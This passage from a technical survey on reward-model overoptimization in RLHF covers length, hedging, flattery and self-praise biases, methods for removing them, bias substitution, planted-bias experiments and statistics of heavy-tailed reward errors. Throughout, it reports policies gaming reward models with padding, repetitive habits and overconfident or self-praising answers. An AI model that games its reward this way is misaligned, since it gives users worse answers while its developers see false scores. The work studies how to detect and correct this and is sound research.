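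Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward for coming close to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers over those of the base policy 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, almost the same as for ordinary RLHF (58%, 58% and 63%). A preference for long answers may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight base-policy answers gave 141 tokens on average and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to write more descriptive answers. If so, the annotators' preference for the longer answers is partly justified.

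All these percentages describe the rise in proxy reward. They don't measure how much of a later fall in true reward is due to length.

*Better Call Reward* reports a recent case in which longer answers did obvious damage. The reward for its legal model counted citations, jargon and words, weighted 1, 0.7 and 0.3, and ignored whether the answer was right. By the end of training, answers to the 84 test questions had grown by 87 words on average. On a larger set of 320 yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of answers that gave a verdict fell from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the verdict last, and by the end of training most answers hit the 256-token limit. The true reward, which was 1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero throughout training because guessing and not answering both score about zero on average.

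Yet length contributed little to the reward. On the paper's scale, 86 extra words add about 0.4 points, while the proxy reward rose by about 2.2. Citations and jargon also make answers longer, so the answers might have grown even if length had not been rewarded. A run with the length weight set to zero would test this, but the paper leaves varying the weights to future work. Raising the token limit might also have prevented much of the collapse.

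### What removal can damage

*BiasReducer* (2026) divides methods for removing a bias into those that retrain the reward model and those that edit one that is already trained. Both have to separate undeserved credit for a feature from credit for real quality that happens to accompany it.

Suppose the true reward is $q$ and the reward model's score is $U=q+0.3L$, where $L$ is length. Let $q$ and $L$ be standard normal under the base policy, with a correlation of 0.5 because better answers tend to be longer. Under exponential reweighting with any reward $R$ built from the two,

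$$\Delta V=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}\;\mathrm{corr}(q,R).$$

The biased score $U$ has a correlation of 0.975 with true reward, so the bias reduces the possible gain by only 2.5%. Suppose a developer fits a line to the score as a function of length. Its slope is 0.8, because length is correlated with quality and the fit attributes some of the effect of quality to length. Subtracting $0.8L$ leaves $q-0.5L$, which has no correlation with length but has a correlation of only 0.87 with true reward, so the corrected reward is worse than the biased one. The right correction is to subtract $0.3L$, the effect of length on the score when quality stays the same.

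### Matching pairs by length

The simplest retraining method changes which preference pairs the reward model is trained on. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between their answers. In groups where the longer answer won more often, they randomly discarded pairs that the longer answer had won until longer and shorter answers won equally often.

Balancing can overcorrect in the same way as the fitted line. If better answers tend to be longer, the longer answer should win more than half the time, and a reward model trained on balanced pairs learns to penalize length to compensate. Keeping only pairs of nearly equal length avoids this distortion, but such pairs contain no information about length, so the reward model may keep whatever length preference it picked up in pretraining.

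The results varied by dataset. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy on test pairs fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the policy trained with the balanced model beat the ordinary RLHF policy in 57% of comparisons, and its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62), and the policy won 44% of comparisons.

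Balancing also throws data away, which can itself make overoptimization worse. A fair test would compare the balanced set with a random subset of the same size.

### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature. To make one, a developer has a language model rewrite an answer to be longer or more flattering, then checks that the content is otherwise the same. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the feature raises the reward model's score. To remove this effect, the developer can add many such pairs to the training data, labeled as ties.

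*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used rewritten answers to test five reward models on school mathematics. For each problem, it compared a wrong answer with a short correct one (171 words on average) and a wordy correct one (477 words). An older model, based on DeBERTa, performed at chance when the correct answer was short but usually ranked the wordy correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models were more likely to rank the wrong answer higher when the correct one was wordy than when it was short. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. A standard length penalty would make such a model worse.

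Having no preference is also the wrong target for some features, such as hedging. Fein and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained one. But hedging is good in a wrong answer and usually unnecessary in a correct one, so how much it should be rewarded depends on whether the answer is correct. Rewriting can also change more than the developer intended, since a longer version may explain more or introduce mistakes.

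### A separate score for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two outputs, a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Their sum has to predict the human preferences. Training also minimizes

$$\big|\rho(r^Q,L)\big|-\rho(r^L,L),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch. This pushes everything related to length into $r^L$. A further term keeps the weights of the two outputs at right angles. After training, the developers discard $r^L$ and optimize the policy against $r^Q$ alone.

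Accuracy on test pairs fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%, and the correlation between score and length almost vanished, but $r^Q$ still usually scored the longer answer in a pair higher. Its ranking matched people's preference in 82.4% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4% of those where they preferred the shorter one. Since people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, $r^Q$ must have scored it higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The correlation may not show this because it mixes answers to different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across all prompts and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n and GRPO respond to these differences within a prompt.

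In the earlier example, a quality score uncorrelated with length would be $q-0.5L$, so this method can discard real quality too. Even so, GPT-4 generally rated policies trained this way higher than policies of similar length trained with an ordinary reward model, and human raters preferred them to policies trained with a length penalty. But *ODIN* doesn't report how a gold reward changed during training, so we can't tell whether the method reduced any fall in it.

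### Subtracting a fitted effect

Subtraction works on a finished reward model. The developer collects answers, measures several features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$, finds the weights $g_i$ with which they best predict the score, and uses

$$U'=U-g_i\,\phi_i$$

as the new reward. The fitted weight is right only for the answers in the sample. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested a more flexible version that fits a curve to length. Across prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation with length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the four newer reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and three had a stronger link with length than before. For one model, the accuracy of best-of-n on school mathematics dropped by 3.6 points.

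Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers $h$ from which it computes the score. They averaged $h$ over wordy answers and over concise ones, scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction $p$, and replaced $h$ with $h-(p\cdot h)\,p$. This greatly reduced the biases related to length, hedging and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. It worked poorly for flattery and for the writing styles of particular language models, perhaps because no single direction captures them. The edit also removes anything else the reward model represents along $p$.

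Researchers disagree about whether preference data can separate a bias from real quality. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is possible in principle, given certain assumptions about how spurious and genuine factors produce the text. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that preference data can't justify the assumptions needed to identify which features cause quality.

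### Penalizing biases as they appear

The methods above require the developer to name the bias beforehand. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) looked for biases during training. Every five steps, a language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers with their scores and described any bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A second language model then checked every new answer for these habits, and each one it found lowered the answer's score by 0.5 points.

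A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 200 steps on counselling replies and on short stories, with separate benchmarks as the measure of true quality.

| Task | Reward | Peak | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 0.32 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.12 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 4.1 |
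| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 1.6 |

The penalties removed 62% of the fall in the counselling score and 61% of the fall for stories. Nobody would have thought to test for most of the habits. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Half of the fall in the counselling score came from one of the benchmark's five scales, which covers communication problems typical of AI. This fits the idea that repetitive habits caused much of the decline.

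Late in training, the reward model's own score was lower with penalties than without (0.92 against 1.00 for counselling), so part of the benefit may come from weaker optimization. Weaker optimization alone would delay the peak without raising it, but both peaks were higher with penalties. However, the penalties also add new information about quality, because they draw on another language model's judgments of good writing. Penalizing equally common but harmless habits would show how much of the benefit comes from the choice of habits.

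Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. Retraining did not prevent reward hacking, though adding the penalties still helped.

### When one bias replaces another

A correction can fail because the policy starts exploiting a different bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the clearest example. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, with four seeds for each setting. With the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, but its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change.

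Without the penalty, confidence and factual accuracy stayed at the base policy's level, so there was no decline for the penalty to correct. The reward model was also one of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested, so it may already have given long answers lower scores. The experiment therefore shows that a correction can cause harm, but it doesn't show that substitution explains why declines persist after a correction that was needed.

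The likely mechanism is that hedging takes words. A penalty on length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. A small model shows when removing one bias makes another worse. Let

$$V=q-\tfrac b2\,(f_1^2+f_2^2),\qquad U=q+\tfrac12 f_1+\tfrac12 f_2,$$

where $f_1$ is length, $f_2$ is confidence and $q$ is the rest of quality, all standard normal under the base policy. An extreme value of either feature does harm, but the reward model simply wants more of both. Let length and confidence have a correlation of −0.6, with $q$ independent of them. Exponential reweighting moves the average of each feature by $\lambda$ times its covariance with the reward, which is only $0.2\lambda$ here, because pursuing one feature holds back the other. The loss of true reward from the two features is $0.04\,b\lambda^2$.

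Removing the credit for length moves confidence by $0.5\lambda$ and length by $-0.3\lambda$. This raises the loss to $0.17\,b\lambda^2$, more than four times what it was before. If the correlation were +0.6, the same removal would cut the loss from $0.64\,b\lambda^2$ to $0.17\,b\lambda^2$. So before removing a bias, developers should check how the feature correlates with other features that the reward model overrates, because the risk is greatest when the correlation is negative.

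Flattery could be another substitute for length. Eight language models wrote 14,375 replies to people describing personal conflicts. Replies that sided with a writer whom other readers had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for the model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour flattery, although flattery didn't change significantly in the GRPO runs.

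Removing one bias can also make GRPO optimize more strongly for unrelated features, because GRPO usually rescales the rewards within each group of answers. If length accounted for most of the variation in reward, removing its effect makes every remaining difference count for more, whether it reflects real quality or another bias.

Tests of the reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule out substitution, where another bias takes the place of the one removed. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves this by constructing four base policies for which all such tests give identical results, even though the same correction succeeds for one and backfires for another. It recommends optimizing a policy against the corrected reward, at least briefly or with best-of-n, and measuring true reward together with length, confidence and flattery. It surveys 30 published methods and finds none reported with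 all the evidence needed to show that a bias was removed without substitution.

### Planting a bias and removing it

With a real reward model, nobody knows how much of the fall a given bias causes, so it's hard to judge how well a correction has worked. Planting a known bias solves this problem. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for a chosen feature to a rubric score. Because the bonus is separate from the rubric score, training without it shows the result of removing the bias perfectly. On medical questions, the model scored 42.8% before training, 36.1% after training with a bonus for self-praise, and 47.4% after training without a bonus, so perfect removal prevented the fall. But a real reward model learns its biases from data and mixes them with everything else it has learned, and no published experiment has planted a bias in the labels, removed it from the trained reward model and measured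 the remaining fall.

A sharper experiment would start with a gold model's scores $G(y)$ and a feature $f(y)$ that is 1 if the answer has it and 0 otherwise, such as a closing paragraph that repeats the answer. For each pair of answers, the label would prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(G(y_1)-G(y_2)+s\,[f(y_1)-f(y_2)]\big).$$

With $s=1$, an answer with the feature beats an equally good one without it 73% of the time. Researchers would then train reward models on these labels, optimize a policy against each, and track the gold reward.

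| Run | Labels | Correction | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Gold | None | Fall from all other causes |
| Planted | Gold plus bonus | None | Fall with the bias added |
| Removed | Gold plus bonus | Planted feature | How well the method works |
| Wrong feature | Gold plus bonus | Irrelevant feature, same method | Effects of retraining, lost data and a new seed |
| Needless | Gold | Planted feature | Real quality that the method destroys |

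If the planted run doesn't end well below the clean one, the bias is too weak to test anything. Otherwise, the share of the damage that the correction repairs is

$$\frac{G_{\text{removed}}-G_{\text{planted}}}{G_{\text{clean}}-G_{\text{planted}}},$$

with all three gold rewards measured at the same KL divergence, well past the planted run's peak. The method deserves credit only for what it repairs beyond the wrong-feature run. Subtracting a fitted effect does almost nothing for an irrelevant feature, so that method needs another control, in which the researchers multiply the uncorrected reward by a constant to give it the same spread as the corrected one. This checks whether the correction helps only by making the KL penalty relatively stronger.

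The experiment needs at least two planted features, one unrelated to gold quality and one that good answers tend to have. The second is the harder test, because removing it can also remove real quality. The choice of features also affects how long the runs must be. Wang and colleagues compared how common each feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. In their instruction-following task, the policy began to exploit a lexical feature at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. The lexical feature was slightly more common in successful answers, while the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. The medical task showed the same pattern.

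The gold model also must not share the planted bias. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark judged by a language model, Wang and colleagues' self-praising instruction-following model scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. They suspect that the judge gives higher scores to some of the same habits.

An incomplete removal can look like a complete one. Take the two-feature model above, but with a single harmful feature $f$ that is independent of $q$ and receives credit $s$. The true reward then peaks at

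$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1+s^2}{2b^2s^4}.$$

With $b=1$, the peak is at 10 nats for $s=0.5$ and at 136 nats for $s=0.25$. If a correction halved the credit from $s=0.5$, a run shorter than 136 nats would show no fall, even though the bias would still be there. A correction that overshoots to $s=-0.5$ would leave the gold curve unchanged. Researchers should therefore also measure the credit left in the corrected reward model, using counterfactual pairs made from the optimized policy's answers.

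### What a remaining fall means

If the gold reward still falls after a correction has repaired nearly all the planted damage, the planted bias isn't the reason. The cause could be heavy-tailed error, but it could also be distribution shift or other biases in the reward model that nobody has named. Baldo and colleagues found 20 bad habits in their counselling run, and the list of active penalties tended to grow as training went on.

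Researchers can find some unknown biases by comparing reward models from different labellers, or by studying the answers that the proxy overscores. They could train a classifier to distinguish between answers that the proxy scores far above the gold model and answers with the same gold reward that the proxy scores correctly, then test it on new prompts. If the classifier succeeds, the errors follow some pattern that a policy could learn, even if nobody can name it. The errors could still be heavy-tailed, because an error can depend on a feature and also be enormous, as in the experiment that rewarded "the". If the classifier fails despite plenty of examples, and the overscored answers have nothing visible in common, rare independent errors become a more plausible explanation.

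## How heavy is the tail of the error, and does it change during optimization?

The sizes of the largest errors can show whether the error has a heavy tail, even when those errors have nothing visible in common. Measuring them requires many scored outputs but no new training. Researchers have measured the tail of the proxy reward this way, and it looks light on ordinary outputs. But the heavy-tail explanation is about the error, not the proxy reward, and none of these studies tracked the error's tail during optimization.

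### Four ways to examine a tail

A quantile plot compares a sample of $n$ values with a reference distribution by plotting the $i$-th smallest value against $Q\big((i-\tfrac12)/n\big)$, where $Q(p)$ is the value that a fraction $p$ of the reference distribution lies below. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, $Q(p)=-\log(1-p)$. If the sample has the same shape as the reference, the points lie on a straight line. Against an exponential reference, the plot of a normal sample flattens at the upper end, while the plot of a heavy-tailed sample keeps getting steeper. The last few points are unreliable because the largest of many exponential draws has a standard deviation of about 1.3 times the distribution's mean, however many draws there are. A single outlier is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail.

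The Hill estimator puts a number on the tail. If $\Pr(X>x)$ falls like $x^{-a}$, it estimates $\xi=1/a$ from the $k$ largest values. With the values in descending order, $x_1\ge x_2\ge\dots$, the estimate is

$$\hat\xi=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{x_i}{x_{k+1}}.$$

Suppose the five largest errors in a sample are 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2. With $k=4$, the ratios to the fifth value are 6, 3, 2 and 1.5. Their logarithms average 1.00, so $\hat\xi$ is 1.00 and the estimated exponent $a = 1/\hat\xi$ is 1. With $k=2$, the ratios to the third value are 3 and 1.5, and $\hat\xi$ is 0.75. The standard error is roughly $\hat\xi/\sqrt k$, or 0.5 for $k=4$, so five values are too few for a precise estimate.

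The choice of $k$ matters a lot. As *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) explains, a small $k$ makes the estimate noisy and a large one makes it biased, because it brings in values that aren't in the tail. Analysts usually plot the estimate against $k$ and look for a flat stretch. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) calls this notoriously difficult, because the curve wanders like a random walk. In its rainfall example, an automatic rule selected either the top 54 values or the top 20, depending on the range of $k$ it could search. (The estimates happened to be close, at 0.29 and 0.28.)

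The Hill estimate has two further problems that are serious for reward models. First, it depends on where zero is, and reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every value in the small sample lowers the estimate for $k=4$ from 1.00 to 0.28. Second, the estimate is positive even for light-tailed data. For a large standard normal sample, it is about 0.29 from the top 10% and 0.13 from the top 1%. The estimate keeps falling as $k$ shrinks, which indicates that the tail is light.

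*Levy-stable distributions revisited* describes power-law distributions with exponents just below 2 for which the Hill estimator greatly underestimates how heavy the tail is, even with 10,000 observations. *Measuring heavy-tailedness of distributions* (2017) calls a good estimate from 30 or fewer observations unrealistic when the sample is slow to take on the tail's eventual shape.

A third tool avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero by using only distances above a threshold $u$. For most familiar distributions, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

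$$\Pr(X-u>y\mid X>u)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi},$$

which becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$ when $\xi=0$. The scale $\sigma$ measures how spread out the excesses are, and the shape $\xi$ measures how slowly the tail falls. A positive $\xi$ means a power law with exponent $1/\xi$, and a negative one means that the values have an upper limit. Normal and exponential tails both have a shape of 0.

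To choose the threshold, *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) recommends fitting the largest

$$M=\min\big(S/5,\;3\sqrt S\big)$$

of $S$ values, a rule based on extensive computational experiments. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) uses the same rule. It was meant for the weights in importance sampling, but it is a sensible starting point for reward errors too. When the true shape is near 0, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt M$. With 1,000 outputs, $M$ is 94 and the standard error is 0.10, which is enough to detect the shape of $\tfrac13$ that a Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom has. Detecting a shape of 0.1 at two standard errors takes 400 values in the tail, and so about 18,000 outputs.

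Some heavy tails are hard for both estimators to detect. Lognormal errors are heavy-tailed, as are Weibull errors like those Zhang and colleagues added to a reward, but their shape approaches 0 at high thresholds. An estimate near 0 is therefore good evidence against a power law but weaker evidence against heavy tails in general.

The last tool is the empirical moment generating function,

$$\hat M(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t x_i}.$$

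If the upper tail is heavy, the true average of $e^{tX}$ is infinite for every positive $t$. The sample average, $\hat M(t)$, is always finite, so analysts check whether it grows faster with $t$ than $e^{t^2/2}$, the true average for a standard normal distribution. This comparison becomes less reliable as $t$ grows. Even with 1,000 draws from a standard normal, the standard error of $\hat M(t)$ is 23% of the true value at $t=2$ and 285% at $t=3$.

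A moment generating function that grows faster than the normal distribution's doesn't imply a heavy tail either. A reward with only two possible values is bounded, so it has no heavy tail. But if 5% of answers get the higher value and the reward is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, its moment generating function at $t=2$ is 306, compared with 7.4 for the standard normal distribution.

### What the measurements found

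Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random, and 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 2 7B-chat wrote, starting from five random tokens.

| Text | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Pythia 1.4B | Approximately normal |
| Random tokens | Starling 7B | Ambiguous: heavier-tailed than normal, with an outlier on the exponential plot |
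| Written by Llama | Starling 7B | Approximately normal; the exponential plot bends downward and the Hill estimate never settles |

For Starling on random tokens, the Hill estimate was around 0.20 at large $k$ and fluctuated at small $k$. A value of 0.20 would fit a heavy-tailed power law with exponent 5, but the estimate for normal scores centred on zero also passes through 0.20 somewhere between the top 10% and the top 1%, so this value alone doesn't show that the tail is heavy. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the text written by Llama, which is much closer than random tokens to what a base policy produces.

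Sampling can't reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with an algorithm that changes tokens step by step to raise the reward. The best input had a reward of 2.2377, compared with a base reward printed as 0.3329. Llama would write this input with a probability of $e^{-1339.7}$. Suppose a policy uses it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is

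$$0.01\,(\log 0.01+1339.7)\approx13.35\text{ nats},$$

and its average reward is higher by only $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)\approx0.019$.

Kwa and colleagues report a gain of 0.0257, which doesn't match the two rewards they list. Adding those rewards instead of subtracting them gives 0.0257, so the base reward may really have been −0.3329. The gain is tiny in either case. A policy that kept only the top 1.6 in a million of Llama's answers would have the same KL divergence. If the scores are normally distributed, its average reward would be 4.9 standard deviations above Llama's.

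An input this improbable would need to score about 1,300 points above the average to raise the average reward by one point for one nat. However, the search looked for high rewards without regard to probability. A policy benefits more from answers that are both badly overscored and fairly likely, and a search for those would have to balance the reward against the log-probability.

The tail also differs between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* estimated it separately for 500 instructions, with 1,024 answers to each. The proxy reward had a fixed maximum, so the researchers applied the Hill estimator to $1/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the reward rescaled to between 0 and 1. This measures how strongly the scores bunch up near the maximum. The estimates varied widely. Each used about $\sqrt{1024}=32$ values, so its standard error is roughly 18%, which is probably too small to explain the variation. The researchers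 warn that estimates from fewer than 50 answers are noisy, and that a distribution with several peaks can also distort them.

None of these measurements used text from an optimized policy. Zhang and colleagues, however, examined rewards from policies trained to exploit a reward model. With a KL penalty, the empirical moment generating function of the reward grew faster than the benchmark for a normal distribution. The gap was smaller with a Rényi penalty of order 2, and smaller still with one of order 4.

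Zhang and colleagues interpret this as heavier tails under the KL penalty. The result does show that the upper part of the distribution was far from normal and that the penalty affected it. But a policy that exploits the reward model in a few percent of its answers would produce the same pattern, even if each exploit raised the reward only modestly, as in the two-value example.

### Why the reward's tail can mislead

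The error can be heavy-tailed even when the proxy reward is light-tailed. The error is the proxy reward minus the true reward ($X=U-V$), so if a reward model gives 2 points to an answer whose true reward is −1,000, the error is 1,002. If the true reward has a heavy lower tail, the error can have a heavy upper tail while the proxy reward stays in its normal range. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unusual.

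A reward can also be heavy-tailed when its error is not. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed because financial returns are. A reward model that measured those profits perfectly would give heavy-tailed rewards with no error.

Where errors occur can matter more than how large they get. *Chasing the Tail* compared made-up proxy rewards that were correct except in one region. One proxy reversed the ranking of the best answers, and another reversed the ranking of the worst. When the proxy was wrong about the best answers, the win rate looked acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapsed as the divergence grew. These errors are bounded, so they have no heavy tail. Error measurements should therefore include both the size of the largest errors and the proxy rewards at which they occur.

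### Measuring the error at each checkpoint

A direct measurement of the error needs a proxy reward and two gold scores, $G_1$ and $G_2$, for every output. The gold scores should have mistakes that are as unrelated as possible, for instance by coming from reward models with different pretraining and different labellers. The procedure has six steps.

1. Save the policy at several KL divergences, including zero, and have each version answer the same prompts. With 200 prompts and 90 answers to each, there are 18,000 outputs per checkpoint.
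2. Score every output with the proxy and both gold models.
3. For each prompt, subtract the base policy's average from each of the three scores. This removes the arbitrary zero. Subtracting the current policy's average instead would hide any overall change.
4. Put the proxy reward on the scale of $G_1$ by dividing it by
$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0(U,G_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}_0(G_1,G_2)},$$
calculated on the base policy's outputs and then kept fixed.
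5. Estimate each output's error as $\hat X=U/b-G_1$, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest errors at each checkpoint.
6. Plot $G_2$ against $\hat X$, and $\hat X$ against $U$.

Regressing $U$ on $G_1$ to find the scale would give too small a slope, because random errors in $G_1$ weaken the relationship. The formula for $b$ uses the second gold score to avoid this problem, which works if the two gold models' errors are unrelated.

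The other problem is that error and quality can appear correlated when they aren't. If $G_1$ underrates an answer, the answer appears to have both a low true reward and a large error. Suppose the true reward and the proxy's error are independent with variance 1, and the gold model's mistakes have variance 0.5. The correlation between $G_1$ and $\hat X$ is then −0.33, although the real correlation is zero. Plotting $\hat X$ against $G_2$ instead of $G_1$ removes the effect.

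This choice of $b$ makes the estimated error uncorrelated with $G_2$ over the base policy's outputs, even if the true error is correlated with it. If the reward model overrates good answers in proportion to their quality, $b$ absorbs that bias, which is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking. Evidence of dependence must therefore come from the shape of the plot. If the error is independent of $G_2$, outputs with very large errors should have the same average $G_2$ as the base policy's outputs overall. If average $G_2$ is lower among the outputs with the largest errors, whatever misleads the reward model also makes the answers worse.

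Mistakes in the gold score can also create a heavy tail. When $G_1$ scores a good answer far too low, $\hat X$ wrongly shows a huge proxy error. Large errors that disappear when $G_2$ replaces $G_1$ are probably of this kind. Both gold models may also be wrong about the strange answers that appear late in optimization, so people should judge at least the few hundred outputs with the largest errors, which is far less work than judging all 18,000.

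Pooling prompts can also produce a heavy tail. Mixing normal distributions with different variances in the right proportions gives exactly a Student-t distribution. So the pooled errors could look like a power law even if the reward model's errors are normal on every prompt, as long as their spread differs between prompts. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so the tail within each prompt is the one that matters. One check is to divide each error by the standard deviation of the base policy's errors on that prompt before pooling. Another is to collect 1,000 answers to each of a few prompts and fit the errors separately for each prompt.

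Errors in answers to the same prompt are correlated, so 18,000 outputs from 200 prompts contain less information than 18,000 outputs from different prompts. The simple $1/\sqrt M$ formula will therefore give confidence intervals that are too narrow. The intervals should instead come from repeatedly resampling whole prompts and refitting.

### A tail can lengthen while the reward model stays the same

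Selection alone can make the measured errors spread out during training. With a fixed reward model, the error on a given answer never changes, so optimization changes only how often the policy writes that answer. A wider spread therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy has moved to answers on which the reward model is less reliable.

Take an error that is independent of the true reward and has an exponential tail, with density $re^{-rx}$ for $x\ge0$. Exponential reweighting with strength $s$ multiplies the density by $e^{sx}$, so the new density is proportional to

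$$e^{-rx}\,e^{sx}=e^{-(r-s)x}.$$

The tail is still exponential, but its rate has dropped from $r$ to $r-s$. The table shows the effect for $r=2$. The last column is the part of the KL divergence that comes from the error.

| Strength $s$ | Rate | Average error | Share of errors above 5 | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.005% | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8% | 1.6 |
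| 1.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 37% | 6.7 |

The share of answers with an error above 5 rises from about 1 in 22,000 to more than 1 in 3. The reward model has not changed, and there is no overoptimization, because under these assumptions the true reward never falls.

The generalized Pareto fit describes this case correctly, since the shape stays at 0 and only the scale $\sigma=1/(r-s)$ grows. The moment generating function is more misleading, because at $t=1$ its true value rises from 2 for the base policy to infinity once $s$ reaches 1, even though the tail stays exponential. A report that errors "became heavier-tailed" during training should therefore give the shape and the scale separately.

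How optimization changes the error's distribution depends on the kind of tail and the optimization method. Reweighting a normal error shifts its average without changing its spread. Best-of-n can't multiply any answer's probability by more than $n$, so it moves an exponential or power-law tail outward but doesn't change its eventual decay rate or exponent.

Strong reweighting can even hide a heavy tail. In the earlier example of a glitch that adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, 96% of the answers have the glitch after reweighting with $s=0.1$. Nearly all the errors are then about 100, so their distribution has no long tail. The base policy's errors are therefore the right place to look for the heavy tail that would cause overoptimization, even though they are harder to sample.

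Best-of-n and exact exponential reweighting select on proxy reward alone, so the errors among equally scored answers to one prompt have the same distribution before and after optimization. To test whether training has done more than this kind of selection, researchers can compare a checkpoint's answers with base-policy answers to the same prompt that score equally high, using best-of-1,000 winners to find enough of them. If the checkpoint's errors are larger at the same score, training has moved the policy towards worse kinds of answers than selection on proxy reward alone would produce. A longer tail in the overall error distribution can't show this.

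### Errors too rare to sample

If none of 16,000 sampled answers contains a particular kind of error, its probability could still be as high as one in 5,300, at 95% confidence. Gao and colleagues selected the best of up to 60,000 answers, and a reinforcement-learning run can produce even more. Kwa and colleagues' samples are therefore too small to rule out some errors that could appear during optimization.

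A small sample can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

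Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often such rare outputs occur. They drew answers from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the modified one. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000, and the method generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting.

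The same idea suits reward errors, because the optimized policy already produces the errors of interest. For any error size $t$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_0(X>t)=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\mathbf 1\{X(y)>t\}\right],$$

where the indicator is 1 if the error exceeds $t$ and 0 otherwise. This is valid only if $\pi$ can produce every such answer that the base policy can. Drawing half the answers from each policy guarantees this, and the weight becomes $\pi_0/(\tfrac12\pi_0+\tfrac12\pi)$, which never exceeds 2.

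In a favourable case, sampling from the mixture takes far fewer answers than sampling directly from the base policy. Suppose an exploit appears in one in a million of the base policy's answers and one in ten of the optimized policy's, and all versions of the exploit have the same weight. Then 2,000 answers from the mixture contain about 100 exploits, enough to estimate the exploit's probability under the base policy to within about 10%. Direct sampling would need 100 million answers for the same precision.

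Real weights are much less even, and a few answers can dominate the average, as a few pairs can when old labels are reweighted. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the weights gives a warning when this happens, and the rule for $M$ was designed for this use. An early checkpoint will usually work better than a late one, because its answers are still fairly likely under the base policy. The estimate can still miss any large error that neither policy happened to produce. It is most useful for estimating how common a known exploit was at the start.

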